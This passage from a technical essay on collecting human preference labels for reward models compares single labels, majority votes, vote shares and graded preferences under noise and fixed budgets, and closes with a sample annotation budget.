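In the 84–16 population, where every pair splits raters 84 to 16, η is 0.161 and a label is worth 0.678² = 0.46 clean labels. The majority of three raters is wrong on only 6.9% of pairs, so it is worth 0.861² = 0.74. Information per pair therefore rises about 1.6 times for three times as many labels. If making a new pair costs as much as c labels, three labels per pair are the better purchase when 1.61/(c + 3) exceeds 1/(c + 1), which happens when c is above about 2.3. The next table shows the information that the same budget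 buys, relative to one label per pair:

| Labels per pair | Pairs are free | A pair costs 1 label | A pair costs 4 labels | A pair costs 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, majority kept | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.15 | 1.47 |
| 5, majority kept | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 1.60 |

As in the cost formula for test sets, extra raters are worth paying for only when pairs are expensive.

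The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every pair has the same flip rate, and that the reward model is flexible enough to represent the majority's preferences. The equal flip rate is unrealistic because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out. In the all-or-nothing population, where raters are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, a majority of three is right no more often than a single vote, so the two extra votes are never worth paying for.

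The calculation also assumes that each new pair is as informative as the last. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. Yet 1.8% of a curated 16-million-pair mixture was enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Collecting more pairs is a good alternative to adding raters only if the new pairs are useful.

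### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy. These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing would score 50%. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 95.4% of it would leave 67%, but keeping 78.9% would leave only 55%, reducing the model's lead over guessing from 20 percentage points to about 5.

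The results are roughly what the approximation predicts. Flipping 30% of labels leaves 0.4² = 0.16 of their information, which is like halving the dataset 2.6 times. On one of the four datasets, SafeRLHF, accuracy rose by 2.4% to 4.7% with each doubling of the data, so the flips should have lowered accuracy by about 6% to 12%, and they lowered it by 6% to 15%.

The flips had a larger effect on confidence. When Shen and colleagues added noise, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies. A pair on which 90% of raters agree has a score difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With 30% of labels flipped, agreement on the same pair falls to 66% and the score difference to 0.66. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the original models were overconfident.

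*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) confirms that accuracy doesn't capture much of the change. Flipping 10% of labels in Anthropic's data lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. This model's average score difference halved when about 16% of labels were flipped, and a larger model's halved at about 33%. Part of this shrinkage is harmless because it doesn't change which response scores higher. For example, with 16% of labels flipped, the preferred response's share of votes in the 90% pair falls to 77% and the score difference falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

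In practice, however, the order did get worse. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored its picks with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. Picks got worse as the flip rate rose, and at 50%, where labels contain no information, they were no better than random. The scores from the models trained on flipped labels kept rising with the number of responses, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

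The effect of flipped labels also depends on which pairs are flipped. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Neither treatment is random noise, because each reverses every label in a recognizable group of pairs. The flip rate alone would not have predicted the different results.

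A simulation with far more data supports the view that random noise slows learning without stopping it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used the Bradley–Terry formula to generate 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, but slightly less tightly. The theory behind the trend predicts that more comparisons are needed for it to appear when labels are noisy.

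### Theory on relabelling

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared paying for a new item and its label with paying for another label on an existing item. They trained decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated raters and found that repeated labels could help even when labels were not especially cheap. The benefit depends on the raters' accuracy. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, but if each is right 90% of the time, going from three raters to 11 adds little.

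Sheng and colleagues also found that relabelling selected items usually works better than relabelling everything. Another label is more useful for an item with two conflicting labels than for one with a dozen identical labels. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) added more ways to select the most uncertain items, and these often worked even better.

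*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) is more favourable to single labels. It bounds the excess error of a classifier trained on a fixed total number of labels. The bound is proportional to √r/(1 − 2β), where r is the number of labels per item and β measures the remaining uncertainty about the true label. One label per item gives the best bound if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. Raters in the 84–16 population are right 83.9% of the time, just above this threshold, and √r/(1 − 2β) is 2.18 for one label and 2.27 for three.

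Such a close result in a worst-case bound isn't conclusive, but in their experiments single labels did better even with much worse raters, including in a simulation where only a fifth of the raters were reliable and the rest chose at random. With 35,000 real labels of objects in photographs, one label per image also gave better results than any larger number up to seven.

This advantage depends on the training method. Khetan and colleagues estimate each rater's quality by comparing the rater's labels with the model's predictions, then give more weight to labels from better raters. A standard method that compares raters only with one another can't estimate their quality when they share no images, so it improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five.

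Both lines of work assume that every item has a true label, which raters sometimes get wrong. That is reasonable for a coding question where one answer is plainly better. But if raters are evenly split over two poems, a rule that sends more raters to uncertain items will keep collecting labels for a pair with no majority favourite. A method that downweights raters who disagree with the model will also downweight careful people with unusual tastes.

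### Majority labels, vote shares and graded preferences

A developer who collects three votes on a pair can train on the majority label or on all three votes. Training on the share of votes each response received is equivalent to training on each vote separately with a third of the weight, because the loss for the share is the average of the losses for the three votes.

Keeping only the majority vote loses more information on some pairs than on others. When raters lean slightly toward one response, three votes carry three times the information of one, but their majority carries only 2.25 times, a loss of 25%. In the 84–16 population, the loss is about 3%. The majority label also exaggerates the raters' preference. In the same population, it would train the model toward a score difference of 2.6, when the raters' actual split corresponds to 1.65.

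*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response, while *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) leaves ties out. Either way, a few votes give only a rough estimate of how raters split. With four votes, a pair that splits raters 70 to 30 will look unanimous for the more popular response 24% of the time. The votes also have to be unfiltered, because a filter like the one Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer3-Preference can turn a 3–2 split into 3–0.

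Graded preferences are a cheaper way to get similar information, since a single rater can answer "slightly better". In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that finer labels make a reward model less prone to fitting noise, provided each label is correct on average. In their experiments, exact preference probabilities, five-level labels and three-level labels all gave higher accuracy than two-level labels. Including some ties also helped when the number of training pairs stayed the same.

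The condition that labels be correct on average is hard to meet. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. If raters use the phrase for pairs where only 60% would, the model will learn a score difference of 1.1 instead of 0.4. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns from the data how large a score difference each grade represents, instead of fixing these numbers in advance. This method did at least as well as fixed numbers, and on held-out data it predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

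How a developer presents the votes during training can matter too. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on individual votes, either cycling through them or drawing one at random for each pass through the data. This worked better than training on vote shares when each image had few votes, and equally well with the full set of votes. Developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data, so using one vote per pass would leave the others unused. They would have to enter each vote as a separate example instead.

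The clearest recent comparison using equal numbers of votes comes from emotion labels. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading a fixed number of votes across more items beat concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, and the difference was significant at 14. Each extra vote on the same item helped less. On one dataset, the first additional vote lowered the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

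None of these experiments compares reward models trained on single votes, majority labels, vote shares and graded labels at the same cost. MultiPref would allow most of that comparison because it has four votes per pair, each with a preference strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) used 9,846 of its pairs and drew one vote at random for each training pair to imitate ordinary data collection. A developer could train one reward model on those single votes and others on all four votes for a quarter of the pairs. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) used a similar design for other tasks, comparing 12,000 items labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times.

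### When to pay for several raters

If specialists write the prompts and check two long reports for each, a pair may cost as much as 20 labels. Five raters per pair would then give 1.6 times as much information for the same money.

The developer could also put the extra effort into choosing the responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies pairs that include the best of N candidate responses, and recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce. The paper says finding the best candidate takes at most log₂ N comparisons, or three for eight candidates. But three is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament of eight, which takes seven comparisons. If people make those comparisons, a larger N uses more of the human labels it was meant to save.

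Overlap between raters also helps a developer find poor ones. The alternative is golden questions, whose answers the developer already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models how raters' commitment affects their labels and uses golden questions to monitor that commitment. These questions work best on clear-cut pairs and give little information about a rater's judgment on close ones. Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check. Wu asked 50 people to justify choosing responses they had actually rejected, and they noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

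Extra votes can also show whether a pair that confuses the reward model divides people too. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset. The average of the five was right on 92.0% of the pairs where the models disagreed least and on 59.4% of those where they disagreed most. An AI judge supplied the correct answers, so the figures may differ with human judges. Votes from several raters could separate the disputed pairs with a clear favourite, which the models have learned badly, from those that are close. The developer should leave the disputed pairs out when estimating variance components.

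Models of vote shares need several votes per pair mainly for testing. A reward model can learn from one vote per pair that pairs of a certain kind split 70 to 30, but one vote can't show whether a particular pair does. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that measuring one pair's share to within ten points takes 28 votes for a 70–30 pair at 75% confidence and 97 for an even split at 95% confidence. A model of individual raters instead needs many labels from each person, with enough overlap in the pairs people rate to separate personal taste from response quality.

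### Dropping disputed pairs

Some developers remove pairs on which raters disagree. Whether this helps depends on what the disagreement means. The next table gives the information per pair from three votes, as a fraction of a clean label:

| Use of the three votes | 84–16 population | All-or-nothing population |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label on every pair | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Majority label on unanimous pairs only | 0.58 | 0.36 |
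| Every pair, weighted by its vote split | 0.76 | 0.36 |

Three raters are unanimous on 59.5% of pairs in both populations. In the 84–16 population, a 2–1 vote identifies the favourite 84% of the time, so dropping those pairs loses a fifth of the information. In the all-or-nothing population, every 2–1 vote comes from an evenly split pair, so dropping those pairs removes only noise. Giving 2–1 votes the right weight is at least as good as keeping them all or dropping them all, but to choose that weight the developer has to know which population the data resemble.

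Lin and colleagues tested a filter that needs no extra votes. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, ranked the pairs by score difference and retrained on those with the largest differences. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed, but language models trained with the new reward models did better. For Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 89.8% of the time when the reward model had used the top 60% of pairs. The figure was 80.1% with all pairs and at most 80.5% with random subsets. Two other language models also improved, but results generally got worse when the filter kept less than 50% to 60% of the pairs.

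Better data may be only part of the explanation. Training on pairs with large differences also makes the reward model's scores more extreme, which increases their effect on the language model during reinforcement learning. Rescaling the scores of the reward model trained on unfiltered data would test this.

Liu and colleagues prove that any label that is correct on average gives the same expected loss as the exact vote share, so a single vote on a close pair is noisy but not biased. This result counters one of Lin and colleagues' arguments for the filter, that single labels distort the training loss on close pairs.

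Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* that clear majorities speed up learning. The reward lost by choosing the wrong response shrinks in proportion to the cube root of the squared estimation error without clear majorities, and almost in proportion to the squared error itself when majorities are very clear. But this result depends on how clear people's preferences are on the prompts the model will face, which deleting close pairs from the training data doesn't change.

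### A budget that combines both kinds of data

A developer can collect mostly single labels and still measure the variance components. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposed labelling some examples once and others several times within a fixed budget. Suppose the developer has $25,000 and pays $0.50 for each new pair and $0.50 for each label. Skywork's developers estimated a similar price, $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair.

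The developer hires 60 raters and randomly divides them into ten groups of six. Each group labels the same 40 randomly chosen pairs, a different 40 for each group. Several days later, every rater labels 20 of their pairs again in a new order. The rest of the money buys one label per pair:

| Part of the project | New pairs | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 23,000 | 23,000 | $23,000 |
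| Crossed subset | 400 | 2,400 | $1,400 |
| Repeats within the subset | 0 | 1,200 | $600 |
| Total | 23,400 | 26,600 | $25,000 |

The crossed subset would estimate inter-rater agreement to within about 2.5 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of raters. The 1,200 repeats would estimate a self-agreement of 85% to within 2 points if the repeats were independent, or 3.4 points if repeats from the same rater had a correlation of 0.1. The two rates together are enough to calculate all three variance components.

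If the developer keeps the 400 crossed pairs out of training to use as a test set, the reward model learns from 23,000 pairs instead of 25,000, which is about an eighth of a halving on a log scale. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of OpenAI's summarization data added 1.1% to accuracy, and their own highest figure for SafeRLHF was 4.7%. The measurement would therefore lower accuracy by between 0.1 and 0.6 points.

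The design also helps the developer screen raters. Each rater contributes about 383 single labels, enough to estimate to within five percentage points how often their labels match the reward model. If a rater's labels match unusually rarely, their 20 repeats can help show whether they have unusual tastes or are guessing.

Collecting the crossed subset first is best, because the results can change how the developer spends the rest of the budget. If inter-rater agreement is 0.73, about 20 of the 400 pairs should split three to three in the 84–16 population and about 67 in the all-or-nothing population. At these prices, one label per pair is better in both cases. If expert prompts raised the cost of a pair to $2, the price of four labels, three raters per pair would be better if about 20 pairs split evenly. With about 67 even splits, that would hold only if the developer gave less weight to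 split votes in training.
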